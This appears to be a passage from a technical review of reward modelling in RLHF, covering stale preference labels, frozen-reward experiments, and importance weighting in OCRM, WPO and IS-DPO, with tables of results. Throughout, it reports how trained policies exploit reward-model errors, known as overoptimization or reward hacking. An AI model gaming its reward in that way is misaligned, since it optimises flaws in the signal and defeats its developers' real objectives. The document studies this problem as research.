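|---|---|---|---|
| First | 75.91% | 58.10% | 17.8 |
| Second | 71.56% | 62.25% | 9.3 |
| Third | 74.81% | 59.01% | 15.8 |

The average gap is 14.3 points, close to the drop between batches at Meta. The similarity may be a coincidence, since the two studies used different kinds of pairs. But the gap appeared in every run, and a change of annotators can't explain it.

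Response length may explain some of the difference. If each token had a 0.1% chance of being unsupported, a 100-token response would contain at least one unsupported token 10% of the time, and a 500-token response 39% of the time. Under ordinary PPO, responses grew almost to the maximum length the researchers allowed. The unsupported group therefore probably contained more long responses, which a reward model might misjudge because of their length even if every token were familiar.

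Agreement also depends on which responses are paired. After enough training, a reward model may prefer nearly every new response to the initial one, because the policy is trained to raise its reward. The reward model's agreement with the gold model would then be close to the new policy's true win rate. Agreement of 58% would mean that the new responses were better about 58% of the time, and would be little evidence of whether the reward model could rank two new responses against each other. Further training depends on that ability to rank new responses, which Meta's comparisons between recent responses come closer to testing.

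Dai and colleagues used their measure of support to build a training method that discourages unsupported tokens. The measure can also flag responses that the reward model is more likely to misjudge, without requiring new labels. Based on these figures, though, the reward model would still be right about most of the flagged responses.

### Training a policy on an old reward

Researchers have to train a policy against a reward model to see how the reward model's errors affect the policy's behavior, because accuracy on pairs doesn't measure this. They used this method with games and simulated robots before applying it to language models.

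In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) fitted a reward model to comparisons between clips one or two seconds long. They normally collected new comparisons throughout training, as the agent's behavior changed. In one variant, they gathered all the labels at the start, and the reward model captured only part of the true reward. In Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, which led to endless volleys. The early clips probably showed few points being won, because an untrained agent rarely wins any.

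This is an early example of overoptimization caused by old labels. It is a fairly clean one because the variant changed only the timing of the labels. It also shows that a reward model can fail even when it favors sensible behavior, since returning the ball is better than missing it.

In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) tested whether a finished reward model could train a new policy. They trained a policy and a reward model together, collecting comparisons as the policy improved. Then they froze the reward model and used it to train a second policy that started with random behavior. If the reward model had learned the task, the second policy should have done about as well as the first.

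In HalfCheetah, where a simulated robot earns reward for running forward without wasting effort, new policies trained on the frozen reward model often did much worse than the first policy. The researchers always used 2,000 comparisons but varied how long the first policy practiced between rounds of labeling. They repeated the process ten times at each setting and trained five new policies each time. When the first policy practiced longer, it ran better, but the new policies ran worse.

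McKinney and colleagues hypothesize that the labeled clips explain this result. The clips ranged from bad running to good with 1 million steps of practice in total, but mostly showed good running with 8 million. A new policy starts out bad and has to pass through mediocre behavior before it becomes good, and the second reward model was trained on few examples of that transition. Misspecification seems an unlikely alternative, because the true reward in HalfCheetah is so simple that the researchers' neural network could probably represent it closely.

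The unfamiliar outputs here were the clumsy ones, whereas in RLHF people usually worry about outputs that have moved beyond the labeled data. RLHF also rarely starts from random behavior. The result is more relevant to developers who reuse a reward model built alongside one policy to train another.

Results in simpler worlds were mixed. In a 10-by-10 grid, giving the first policy more training did not noticeably harm the new policies, even though the learned reward moved further from the true one by a standard measure of distance. In a larger grid with an inside and an outside room, the agent earned reward for staying inside. The first policy mostly stayed there, so the reward model saw few examples from outside and sometimes mistakenly gave places outside very high scores. Some of the new policies earned almost no true reward.

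Averaging five reward models fixed the problem in the two-room grid. The models made different mistakes about the outside room, so averaging reduced the most extreme scores, and every new policy did at least as well as the first. Averaging works only when the models' errors differ. McKinney and colleagues caution that what helps in small environments may not help in larger ones.

### Reward models from a different lineage

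*RewardBench 2* (2025) is a benchmark that mostly tests whether reward models can pick the one correct response out of four. It also includes an experiment on how much it matters whether a reward model is built from a language model closely related to the policy. The researchers used 17 reward models to train the same policy with PPO. The policy was an early version of Tulu 3, fine-tuned from the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, and it averaged 54.1 on nine tasks before this training.

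| Reward model | Benchmark score | Policy's score after PPO | Score with best-of-16 sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built from Tulu, with matching prompts (9 models) | 49.8–68.7 | 59.5–60.7 | 48.0–53.8 |
| Built from Llama 3.1 Instruct (3 models) | 69.4–72.9 | 54.5–56.4 | 54.7–56.4 |
| Built from Tulu, with different prompts (2 models) | 65.6–66.7 | 57.0–58.5 | 49.2–50.0 |

The remaining three models were deliberately made bad by training them on reversed preferences. The last two columns average over different sets of tasks, so they aren't comparable with each other.

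The three reward models built from Llama 3.1 Instruct, Meta's own fine-tuned version of Llama 3.1, had the highest benchmark scores and gave the best results when used to pick the best of 16 responses. Yet they improved the policy very little in PPO. Best-of-16 selection stays within 1.8 nats of the original policy, while PPO can move further. These results fit the idea that a reward model may work well close to the policy's starting point and fail further away. *RewardBench 2* does not test this idea, because it does not measure accuracy on the policy's later responses.

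The choice of labeled responses did not cause the difference. One Llama-based reward model was trained on the same Tulu preference data as several of the Tulu-based ones, with the same learning rate and number of passes through the data as two of them. The policy trained with it scored 56.4, while the policies trained with those two scored 59.5 and 60.3. Since the labels were the same, the gap must come from how each starting model generalized from them or how it spread its scores. The benchmark paper cites earlier work showing that a reward model can rank responses correctly and still train a policy poorly if its scores for that policy's responses barely vary.

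The results for different prompts are closer to the selection problem. Two Tulu-based models learned only from Skywork, a dataset whose prompts differed from those used in PPO. The policies trained with them scored 57.0 and 58.5, somewhat below the matched group. Skywork's responses and labels also differed, so the prompts may not account for the whole difference.

The researchers reported the best checkpoint from each run, so the experiment tests how much a reward model can improve a policy. Reporting results this way could hide overoptimization, because a policy that improved slightly and then collapsed might get the same score as one that never learned much.

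They also compared how reward models ranked responses from eight language models to 977 prompts. Reward models ranked responses from their own base model, or a closely related model, slightly higher than other reward models did. Separately, reward models trained on the Tulu data, which includes Tulu's own responses, ranked Tulu's responses higher than reward models trained on Skywork did. A fixed bonus of this kind would cancel out between two Tulu responses, but it could distort a comparison between Tulu and another model, or between an old policy and a new one that writes differently.

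## When can importance weighting work, and when do the weights break down?

Developers can sometimes improve a reward model without collecting new labels by using importance weighting. They retrain the model on the old comparisons, but give more weight to those that the new policy would be more likely to produce. Shimodaira analyzed this method in 2000 in *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function*. With enough data, it gives a misspecified reward model the best fit for the new policy's responses instead of the old policy's. But the amount of data needed grows very quickly as the policies diverge, because a few comparisons then carry nearly all the weight. Long training can also make large neural networks insensitive to the weights.

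### From the old loss to the new one

Kimura and Hino (2024), in *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning*, write out the derivation. Let x be an input and y its label. Under covariate shift, P(y | x) stays the same while the input's probability changes from p_old(x) to p_new(x). The average loss on new inputs is

Σ p_new(x) · P(y | x) · loss(x, y) = Σ p_old(x) · P(y | x) · [p_new(x) / p_old(x)] · loss(x, y).

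The right-hand side multiplies and divides by p_old(x), which makes it an average over old inputs. Developers can therefore estimate it from the data they already have by multiplying each example's loss by the ratio in brackets, called the importance weight. An input that is three times as common under the new distribution gets a weight of three, and the weights average one over the old distribution.

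In reward modeling, an example consists of a prompt, a winning response and a losing one. Its probability is the chance of the prompt, times the policy's probability for each response, times the chance that a person prefers the winner. Ackermann and colleagues point out that the first and last of these are the same for both policies, so they cancel:

weight = [new probability of winner / old probability of winner] × [new probability of loser / old probability of loser].

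A pair's weight is the product of two ratios, one for each response, that compare how likely the new and old policies are to write it. Calculating the weight doesn't require the true preference probability, and swapping the winner and the loser doesn't change it. If the new policy is 20 times as likely as the old policy to write one response and 5 times as likely to write the other, the pair gets a weight of 100. If the second ratio is a twentieth instead, the weight is 1. Large weights therefore go to pairs in which the new policy favors both responses, since those are the pairs it would produce itself.

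### What the derivation assumes

The old policy must give a nonzero probability to every response the new policy can produce, because that probability is the denominator of the importance weight. Ackermann and colleagues note that language models formally meet this condition, since they give every possible response some probability. This is weak reassurance, because weighting cannot add responses that are missing from the dataset. Some sampling methods also discard unlikely tokens, which makes the probability of many responses exactly zero.

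Developers must also know the old policy's probabilities, which they can compute if they still have the model. But preference datasets often mix responses from several sources, and the Stiennon experiments included summaries written by Reddit users, which have no policy probabilities. Statistical methods can instead estimate the ratio of the new and old probabilities from samples of the two distributions. Kimura and Hino warn that these estimates become much less accurate when the distributions are far apart, which is when a correction matters most.

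*WPO* (2024) computes its weights without using the old policy. It modifies direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. WPO weights each pair by the new policy's probabilities, adjusted for length. Ackermann and colleagues show that weighting by the new policy's probability alone is correct only if the old policy was equally likely to write every response. Otherwise, the data contain more of the responses that the old policy was more likely to write, and this weighting doesn't correct for that.

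The last condition is selection on observables, meaning that the chance of getting a label depends only on recorded features. Kimura and Hino cite a 2004 theorem by Zadrozny showing that, in this case, weighting each labeled example by the inverse of that chance recovers the right average loss. If developers sent every short pair to labelers but only a quarter of the long ones, each labeled long pair should count four times as much as a short one. No such weight exists when selection depends on something unobserved, as when developers kept pairs because three judges agreed.

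### How many comparisons are left

Weighted data is less informative than its size suggests. Suppose nine examples have a weight of 0.1 and a tenth has a weight of 9.1. The weights average one, but the result depends almost entirely on the tenth example. The usual measure of this loss is the effective sample size,

(sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights),

which is 100/82.9, or 1.2, in this case. For a large sample of n examples, it is close to n divided by the mean squared weight.

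In the earlier one-feature example, detail t follows N(0,1) under the old policy and N(m,1) under the new one. The weight of a response is then e^(mt − m²/2), and the mean squared weight is e^(m²). Because the two responses in a pair are independent, the mean squared weight for pairs is the square of this, e^(2m²).

| m | KL divergence (nats) | Mean squared weight, single responses | Effective size of 10,000 responses | Effective size of 10,000 pairs |
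|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 2.7 | 3,700 | 1,350 |
| 2 | 2 | 55 | 183 | 3.4 |
| 3 | 4.5 | 8,100 | 1.2 | 0.0002 |
| 4 | 8 | 8.9 million | 0.001 | about 10⁻¹⁰ |

At m = 3, 10,000 single responses are worth about one. A figure far below one means that 10,000 examples are far too few. True reward in this example peaks at m = 2, so developers would want a corrected reward model by then at the latest, but even at m = 2, 100,000 pairs would be worth only about 34.

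These figures are somewhat too pessimistic. At m = 3, the mean squared weight comes mostly from responses with t near 6, and the old policy writes a response above 6 only once in a billion attempts. A real sample of 10,000 would contain none of them, so a developer would typically compute an effective size of a few dozen from it. The same effect can make a simulation inaccurate. Sanz-Alonso (2016), in *Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size*, used 100 million simulated draws to estimate the mean squared weight for this pair of distributions. For a shift of 3.5, this gave a minimum sample of about 10,000, while the exact value of the same formula is about 170,000.

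Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015) give a more realistic requirement in *The Sample Size Required in Importance Sampling*. They proved that accurate weighted averages take roughly e^KL samples, with the KL divergence in nats. Having far more samples than that makes the weighted average of any reasonably well-behaved quantity accurate. With far fewer, even the weights are unlikely to average close to one, so an average far from one is a sign that developers have too few samples. For single responses at m = 3, e^KL is about 90, well below the 8,100 that the mean squared weight suggests.

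A pair has twice the KL divergence of a single response, so the requirement grows much faster:

| KL divergence per response | Single responses needed | Pairs needed |
|---|---|---|
| 4.5 nats | 90 | 8,100 |
| 10 nats | 22,000 | 485 million |
| 20 nats | 485 million | 2.4 × 10¹⁷ |

These figures are order-of-magnitude estimates at best. The theorem leaves a margin that depends on how much the logarithm of the weight varies among the new policy's responses. In the one-feature example at 10 nats, that margin is a factor of roughly 90 in either direction for single responses. A particular reward model might also need fewer labels than the theorem's lower bound, which applies to the hardest quantity to estimate. Neither adjustment makes much difference to a requirement of 10¹⁷ comparisons.

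Divergences of this size are common because they add up over the tokens of a response. A policy that moves by 0.1 nats per token has moved by 10 nats after 100 tokens. Ackermann and colleagues plot some of their training runs on a scale that reaches 80 nats, where e^KL is about 5 × 10³⁴. Their theoretical error bound for weighted reward modeling is proportional to the largest possible weight and inversely proportional to the square root of the number of comparisons. If the largest weight is 10, reaching the same bound therefore takes 100 times as many comparisons as it would if the largest weight were 1. In the one-feature example, the weights have no upper limit, so the bound is infinite however many comparisons are collected.

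### Best-of-n keeps the weights small

Importance weighting works much better with best-of-n sampling. Let a response's rank v be the share of the old policy's possible responses to the same prompt that get a lower reward model score. The best of n draws has rank v with density n·v^(n−1), which is also the importance weight. The proofs in *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) rely on this formula. With n = 16, a response at the median gets a weight of 0.0005, one at the 90th percentile gets 3.3, and one at the 99th gets 13.8.

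The weight cannot exceed n, as *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) also proves. The mean squared weight is the average of n²·v^(2n−2) over all ranks v, or n²/(2n − 1). The effective sample size is therefore (2n − 1)/n² of the actual sample size, or 12% for n = 16. This formula assumes that no two responses have the same score. A bound in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) implies that the fraction is at least this large under weaker assumptions.

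| n | KL divergence (nats) | Effective size of 10,000 responses | Effective size of 10,000 pairs | Same KL in the one-feature example, 10,000 responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.6 | 4,400 | 1,900 | 2,800 |
| 16 | 1.8 | 1,200 | 147 | 250 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 20 | 0.04 | 0.07 |

So KL divergence alone doesn't determine how well weighting works, because two policies can have the same divergence from the old one while one has far more extreme weights. This is why theoretical work on alignment, such as *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025), also tracks the largest and the average probability ratio, called coverage coefficients. Reinforcement learning puts no comparable limit on the ratio. With a KL penalty of β = 0.1, each extra point of reward multiplies a response's probability under the optimal policy by about 22,000.

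Best-of-n weights are also easy to compute. A developer can have the old policy generate a few hundred more responses to a prompt, score them all, and see where each labeled response ranks. This requires no token probabilities or human labels.

### Trading variance for bias

Statisticians often shrink the largest weights because a few huge ones cause most of the problems. The corrected loss then no longer matches the new policy exactly, but it depends on more of the data.

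Flattening, which Shimodaira proposed, raises each weight to a power η between 0 and 1. With η = 0 every example counts equally, and with η = 1 the weights are unchanged. Clipping replaces every weight above some limit with the limit itself. Relative weights, which *Relative Density-Ratio Estimation for Robust Distribution Comparison* developed in 2011, compare the new policy with a mixture of both policies:

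relative weight = p_new / (s · p_new + (1 − s) · p_old).

Suppose the new policy's share of the mixture, s, is 0.1. An original weight of 1 stays at 1, a weight of 100 becomes 9.2, and no weight can exceed 1/s, which is 10 here. *Relative Density-Ratio Estimation for Robust Distribution Comparison* (2011) reports that a larger share makes the ratio smoother and usually easier to estimate.

The one-feature example shows the drawback of shrinking the weights. In that example, weights raised to the power η are the correct weights for a policy whose mean is ηm, so flattening them corrects for a policy only part of the way to the new one. The table uses m = 3, where the best linear slope for the new policy is −0.5, and assumes that labelers report the reward of single responses.

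| Weights at m = 3 | Slope learned with unlimited data | Effective size of 10,000 responses |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 10,000 |
| Flattened, η = 0.5 | 0.25 | 1,050 |
| Clipped at 10 | 0.07 | 630 |
| Flattened, η = 0.75 | −0.13 | 63 |
| Full weights | −0.50 | 1.2 |

Flattening with η = 0.5 keeps a useful amount of data and removes half of the error in the slope, but the reward model would still push the policy toward more detail. The slope's sign becomes correct only when η exceeds two thirds, and by then 10,000 responses have an effective sample size below 183. A partly corrected reward model could still slow overoptimization, because a flatter slope pushes the policy less strongly.

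Choosing η is hard without new labels, because developers need to know how the reward model trained with each η performs on the new policy's responses. They can estimate this by weighting the errors on held-out examples, but the estimate then also depends on a few heavily weighted examples. Kimura and Hino cite experiments in which such estimates were consistently too optimistic. Ackermann and colleagues chose an exponent of 0.001 for their language model experiments, small enough to turn a weight of one million into 1.014.

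### Networks that ignore the weights

A shortage of effective data would affect any model, but Byrd and Lipton (2019), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, found another problem that is specific to models flexible enough to fit all their training data. They trained a network to tell cats from dogs, using 5,000 pictures of each, and weighted one class more heavily than the other by factors of up to 256. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images the network labeled as dogs, but after many passes through the data, the effect disappeared for most of the weights they tried. On average, 82% of the differently weighted networks agreed on a test image, similar to the 78% for networks that differed only in their random starting parameters.

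The same thing happened with BERT, a language model that Byrd and Lipton trained to recognize paraphrases. The most heavily weighted versions took over 100 passes through the training data to settle, whereas developers usually train BERT for three or four. Early stopping and L2 regularization, which penalizes large parameters, each preserved some of the weights' effect. But the strength of the correction then depends on the stopping time or the size of the penalty, and they had no principled way to choose either.

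Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, explain why this happens. In reward modeling terms, suppose the reward model already scores every winner in the training data above its loser. It can then keep lowering the loss by stretching all its scores, so the gaps between winners and losers grow without limit. For a large gap z, the Bradley-Terry loss is almost exactly e^(−z), and a weight w turns this into

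w · e^(−z) = e^(−(z − log w)).

A weight of 256 therefore has the same effect as making the gap 5.5 points smaller. That matters when gaps are around 5 points, but hardly at all when they are in the hundreds. Xu and colleagues proved that, for linear models, training converges to the maximum-margin solution whatever the weights are. This solution makes the smallest gap as large as possible relative to the size of the parameters. The weights affect only how fast training converges, and convergence is slow, with an error that shrinks as one over the logarithm of the number of steps.

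A network flexible enough to fit every training label may still need weights, because fitting those labels doesn't guarantee correct predictions on other inputs. Byrd and Lipton raise the objection that such a network doesn't need them, which is true of a correctly specified model with enough data. Xu and colleagues also bounded a network's error on new inputs, and one term of the bound shrinks with the square root of the effective sample size instead of the actual one. A large shift can therefore still increase its error when the weights no longer influence the fit.

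Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021), in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, replied that the loss function causes the problem. They replaced its exponential tail with one that falls more slowly, such as 1/z. A weight of 256 then has the same effect as dividing the gap by 256, so the weight still matters however large the gap becomes. In a theoretical example with very unequal classes, they proved that the maximum-margin solution gets at least an eighth of balanced test cases wrong, while their loss can bring the error close to zero. On two image datasets, their loss improved test accuracy by up to 9% over the weighted standard loss.

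Their solution may not suit reward models. The Bradley-Terry loss makes score differences correspond to preference probabilities, and a loss with a different tail would lose that correspondence. The KL penalty depends on the scale of the scores, so developers would have to retune it. The theory also requires cubing the usual weights, which would leave even fewer effective comparisons.

Byrd and Lipton found that leaving out training examples changed their networks' predictions, even though weighting them did not. A developer could likewise keep each comparison with a probability proportional to its weight. For best-of-16, the largest weight of a pair is 256, so this would keep about 390 of 100,000 comparisons. For a policy trained with reinforcement learning, it would usually keep almost none.

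Noise in human preferences may reduce the problem. If two people disagree about the same pair, no reward model can fit both labels, and the gap between the two responses' rewards stays finite. Xu and colleagues proved for linear models that the weights determine the solution on the part of the data that the model can't separate. But when Byrd and Lipton flipped 5% of their labels, the weights still had little effect, because the network memorized the wrong labels. Most preference datasets have only one label per pair, so a large reward model could also memorize the noise if it trained for long enough.

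Many developers train reward models for a single pass through the comparisons, so the effect of importance weights often doesn't have time to fade. Byrd and Lipton saw clear effects from the weights in this early phase of training, although their experiments used class weights rather than probability ratios. But large weights cause a different problem in a single pass. Training uses each comparison only once, so a weight of 1,000 means one update a thousand times as large as usual. Such an update could destabilize training, and the limits that developers commonly place on the size of updates would cancel most of the weight.

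## What happened when importance weighting was tried on preference data?

Ackermann and colleagues ran the most direct test of importance weighting in reward modeling. Their method, Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling (OCRM), retrains the reward model on reweighted old comparisons as the policy changes. It beat standard training on every language model they tried. However, the weights were almost equal, and most of the gain seems to come from a change to the KL penalty made at the same time. Other researchers have added weights to methods that train a policy directly on comparisons. Those gains were smaller and probably came more from slowing training than from correcting the selection bias.

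### How OCRM works

Every policy update changes the correct weights, so in theory the reward model needs a new fit after each one. That would cost too much, and OCRM works in rounds instead:

1. Fit a reward model to the old policy's comparisons. In the first round every weight is one, so this is ordinary reward modeling.
2. Train the policy against it with PPO for a fixed number of samples (100,000 in the main experiments).
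3. Compute how probable the current policy and the old policy each make the responses in every old comparison, and turn the ratios into weights.
4. Fit a new reward model to the same comparisons, using those weights.
5. Continue training the policy against the new model, then go back to step 3.

A run with two rounds therefore uses one weighted reward model, and a run with three rounds uses two.

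The KL penalty in each round measures distance from the policy that started the round instead of from the old policy, because the new reward model should be accurate around the current policy. Between rounds, Ackermann and colleagues also reset the optimizer and the value function, a network PPO uses to predict how much reward a response will earn.

They proved that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

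excess loss ≤ 4 · W · 𝓡 + W · C · √(2 · ln(2/δ) / N).

The excess loss is how much worse the weighted reward model does on the current policy's pairs than the best reward model of the same kind. N is the number of comparisons, W is the largest possible weight, and C is the largest possible loss on one comparison. The Rademacher complexity 𝓡 measures how easily reward models of this kind can fit random labels, and it shrinks as N grows.

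The bound is weak in practice. With the 278,496 comparisons in the language model experiments, scores between −2 and 2, and δ at 5%, the second term alone is about 0.02 · W, where W is the largest weight. A reward model that gives every response the same score has a loss of 0.69, so the bound guarantees nothing useful once W passes about 33. A single pair with a log ratio of 3.5 nats is enough to reach that weight.

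OCRM worked as intended in the two-dimensional problem, which used the full weights. Refitting the reward model after every 200,000 samples made it more accurate near the current policy, and by the third round the policy was close to optimal. The old policy's wide coverage made this much easier than it would be with text. Each action was a point in a square, and even at the corners the old policy's density was about a twenty-fifth of its peak. A policy that copied the old one but stayed inside a patch holding 1% of its samples would have a KL divergence from it of only 4.6 nats.

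### Results on language models

For language models, Ackermann and colleagues used a gold reward model with 8 billion parameters to label pairs of responses from the old policy, always marking the higher-scoring response as preferred. The table gives each trained policy's win rate, the percentage of cases in which the gold model scored its response higher than the dataset's reference response. They excluded long prompts and answers from the chatbot task.

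| Task and model | DPO | WPO | PPO | OCRM, two rounds | OCRM, three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 43.7 | 47.0 | 62.9 | 71.4 | 73.6 |
| Summaries, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 76.1 | 77.1 | 80.5 | 87.7 | 89.6 |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 64.8 | 64.5 | 47.3 | 63.4 | 75.4 |
| Summaries, Pythia 6.9B | 70.3 | 71.5 | 64.9 | 78.6 | 79.8 |
| Chatbot, Pythia 1B | 12.4 | 10.9 | 21.3 | 25.3 | 24.5 |
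| Chatbot, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 67.6 | 64.5 | 66.1 | 68.5 | 69.5 |

The 6.9-billion-parameter row uses GRPO, a related algorithm, instead of PPO. The first row averages three runs, while the others come from single runs. The standard deviations in the first row are 2.7 points for PPO and 1.7 for three rounds of OCRM, so its 10.7-point gain is much larger than the variation between runs. The 28-point gain for Pythia 2.8B looks inflated, because PPO did worse with that model than with the smaller Pythia 1B, which suggests the baseline run went badly. The chatbot gains of about three points are no larger than the variation between runs in the first row.

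OCRM also beat a baseline that trains the reward model on synthetic labels for the new policy's outputs in all four comparisons that included that baseline. The gain held with a different gold model too. When GPT-4.1 nano, a small commercial language model, did both the labeling and the judging, the win rate rose from 57.0% with PPO to 70.4% with three rounds of OCRM. The extra reward model training made the whole process take about 19% longer.

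### Where the gain came from

These results show that the full procedure works better than ordinary PPO. They are much weaker evidence for importance weighting, because the weights hardly differed from one another.

Ackermann and colleagues chose an exponent of 0.001 for the importance weights, so a pair that the new policy makes 100 nats more probable gets a weight of 1.105 instead of about 10⁴³. Their main experiments also used relative weights with a one-tenth share for the new policy, which capped every weight at 1.0023. The weights of pairs that the new policy avoids could move somewhat further from 1, falling to 0.905 at a log ratio of −100.

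Such weights correct little in the one-feature example. For a policy 40 nats from the old one, the best linear slope is −3.5, but weights raised to the power 0.001 would move the learned slope only from 1 to 0.996.

Using full importance weights wasn't realistic. By the e^KL rule, 278,496 pairs are enough for a divergence of about 12.5 nats per pair, or 6 nats per response, but these policies moved by tens of nats. OCRM also kept its advantage over PPO when the researchers shrank the dataset. This is expected if the weights were nearly equal, but would be surprising if the reward model relied on a few heavily weighted pairs.

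In an appendix, Ackermann and colleagues defend the exponent as roughly the geometric mean of the token ratios, since responses in the chatbot task have 106 tokens. But a geometric mean over 106 tokens needs an exponent of 1/106, or 0.009, about nine times theirs. Even over the tokens of both responses in a pair, the exponent would be nearly five times theirs. A true geometric mean wouldn't be an exact correction either. *Rethinking Importance Sampling in LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) points out that normalizing the same kind of ratio by length in policy training makes it more stable but biased.

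An ablation that adds parts of the method one at a time is more informative. Each row is a single run with Pythia 1B on the summarization task.

| Version | Win rate | Gain over PPO in points |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 59.6% | – |
| PPO, resetting the value function and optimizer | 60.0% | 0.4 |
| PPO, moving the KL reference | 67.5% | 7.9 |
| OCRM, two rounds | 68.6% | 9.0 |
| OCRM, three rounds | 71.7% | 12.1 |

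Moving the KL reference while keeping the first reward model produced 88% of the two-round gain and 65% of the three-round gain. The remaining 1.1 points after two rounds are well within the variation between runs. The remaining 4.2 points after three rounds could be a real effect, but one run of each version isn't enough to establish that. The ablation description also doesn't specify how many times the third version moved its reference, so it is unclear which OCRM run is the fairer comparison.

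Even if the 4-point difference is real, the weights may not have caused it. No experiment included a reward model refitted with equal weights, so refitting alone could be responsible. A second reward model trained on the same comparisons will probably make some different mistakes, and the policy would then stop earning reward for exploiting the first model's errors. Averaging five reward models helped McKinney and colleagues for a similar reason.

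Ackermann and colleagues also tried stronger weights. With two rounds, the win rate was 74.3% at an exponent of 0.001, 70.0% at 0.003, 74.3% at 0.01 and 72.2% at 0.03, compared with 64.4% for PPO. For two pairs whose log ratios differ by 100 nats, an exponent of 0.001 makes one count 10% more than the other, while 0.03 makes it count 20 times as much. If the weights caused the gain, such a large change should have visibly affected the win rate, but there is no trend. The results are consistent with weights that do nothing and single runs that vary by a few points. PPO's win rate also varied, from 59.6% in the ablation to 64.4% here.

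The results for different round lengths also suggest that the weights matter little. Rounds of 100,000 samples gave the best final results, and rounds of 10,000 did significantly worse. If the weights mattered, shorter rounds should have helped, because more frequent refitting keeps the weights closer to the current policy. Ackermann and colleagues suggest that shorter rounds did worse because the value function is inaccurate after each reset and guides the policy poorly for a while.

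*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) offers an explanation that doesn't involve importance weights. It studies moving the KL reference on the same summarization task with the same gold model, and argues that long training between resets leads the policy to flat maxima, meaning parameter settings around which the reward changes little. This requires training to continue after the reward stops rising, which would also explain why longer rounds worked better in OCRM.

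Moving the reference seems to do more than weaken the KL penalty. Ackermann and colleagues tested that simpler explanation by lowering β in ordinary PPO. The gold score improved, but no value of β matched OCRM.

The missing experiment is OCRM with the exponent set to zero, which would make every weight one and leave everything else the same. A three-round run took about 11 hours on eight GPUs, and the equal-weight version would be slightly faster because it would have no weights to compute. Repeating both versions over several seeds would show whether the weights contribute anything.

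### Weights in the policy's own loss

DPO treats

β · log(new probability / old probability)

as the reward of a response and puts that into the Bradley-Terry loss. Training then makes winners more probable relative to losers, compared with where they started. The comparisons stay fixed while the policy moves away from them, so DPO has the same selection problem. Researchers have tried three kinds of weights to deal with it.

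*WPO* uses only the current policy's probabilities. In *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) used the full ratio for both responses and called the DPO version of their method IS-DPO. In *Importance Weighting for Aligning Language Models Under Deployment Distribution Shift*, Lodkaew, Fang and colleagues (2025) used a method they call IW-DPO to address a different gap, between the training comparisons and the ones that matter once people use the model.

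| Method | Weight on a pair | How it avoids extreme weights | Gain over DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| WPO | Current policy's probability of each response | Averages over tokens and adjusts for the policy's confidence | 3.8 and 5.6 points on AlpacaEval 2 |
| IS-DPO | New probability divided by old, for both responses | Clips large weights | About 3 points on a dialogue dataset |
| IW-DPO | Probability in use divided by probability in training, for the whole comparison | Reduces each comparison to one or two numbers before estimating the ratio | About 4% in overall win rate |

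WPO's choice of weight makes practical sense for its data, which were 63,000 comparisons between responses from other models, including GPT-4 and Llama 2. There was no single old policy whose probabilities could go in the denominator. To weight a response, WPO divides the probability of each token by the average probability of a token that the policy samples at that point, then takes the geometric mean of the results. The division keeps the weights of the policy's typical responses close to one, even on prompts where the policy spreads its probability over many tokens.

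AlpacaEval 2 uses an automated judge to compare a model's answers with those of GPT-4 Turbo, and adjusts for length. On this benchmark, WPO raised the win rate of a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model from 20.6% to 24.4%, and that of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model from 28.2% to 33.8%. These are averages over five runs, with standard deviations of 0.5 to 1.4 points. Without WPO's adjustment for confidence, the gain on Mistral was 1.4 points instead of 3.8.

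WPO's developers also tried weighting each pair by the probability of only one of its responses. Using only the loser's probability worked about as well as using both, although a correction for selection should need both. Using only the winner's was worse than WPO in every case and worse than plain DPO in most.

The loser's weight probably helps because DPO can otherwise keep lowering the loser's probability long after the policy has stopped writing anything like it. If the weight is the loser's own probability, this downward pressure weakens as the response becomes unlikely. The underlying incentive remains, though. As *Does Expert Supervision Improve Text-to-Speech?* (2026) notes in its description of the two methods, WPO keeps DPO's objective, and a policy can satisfy that objective while making both responses less probable, as long as the loser's probability falls further.

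In Ackermann and colleagues' experiments, WPO outperformed DPO in three of the six comparisons and did worse in the other three, including both chatbot tasks, although they describe it as a consistent improvement. They used a simpler version of WPO that only normalizes for length, which may account for some of the difference.

### Early stopping by importance weight

Nguyen and colleagues addressed a weakness in how DPO limits the policy's movement. Part of the DPO loss behaves like a KL penalty close to the old policy, but not further away, because the loss averages over the old policy's responses while the KL divergence averages over the new policy's. In a problem with four possible actions, they compared the direction in which this part of the loss pushes the policy with that of a real KL penalty. With a small β, the two directions could be opposite. Adding importance weights kept them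 closely aligned.

The next experiment used a 3-billion-parameter Llama model trained on summaries labeled by a gold reward model. With β at 0.01, the win rates of most of the other methods peaked after 30% to 40% of the data and then declined. IS-DPO's win rate kept improving or stayed level, and its KL divergence leveled off at about 30 nats. On Anthropic's dialogue data, GPT-4 preferred IS-DPO's answers to the dataset's chosen ones 74.0% of the time, compared with 71.1% for DPO.

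At 30 nats per response, accurate weighting would take about 10²⁶ pairs, so IS-DPO can't have been estimating the new policy's loss accurately. The best clipping limit was also low, at 1 on a logarithmic scale, so no pair could have a weight above about 2.7 (assuming natural logarithms). There was no lower limit, so weights could fall to zero.

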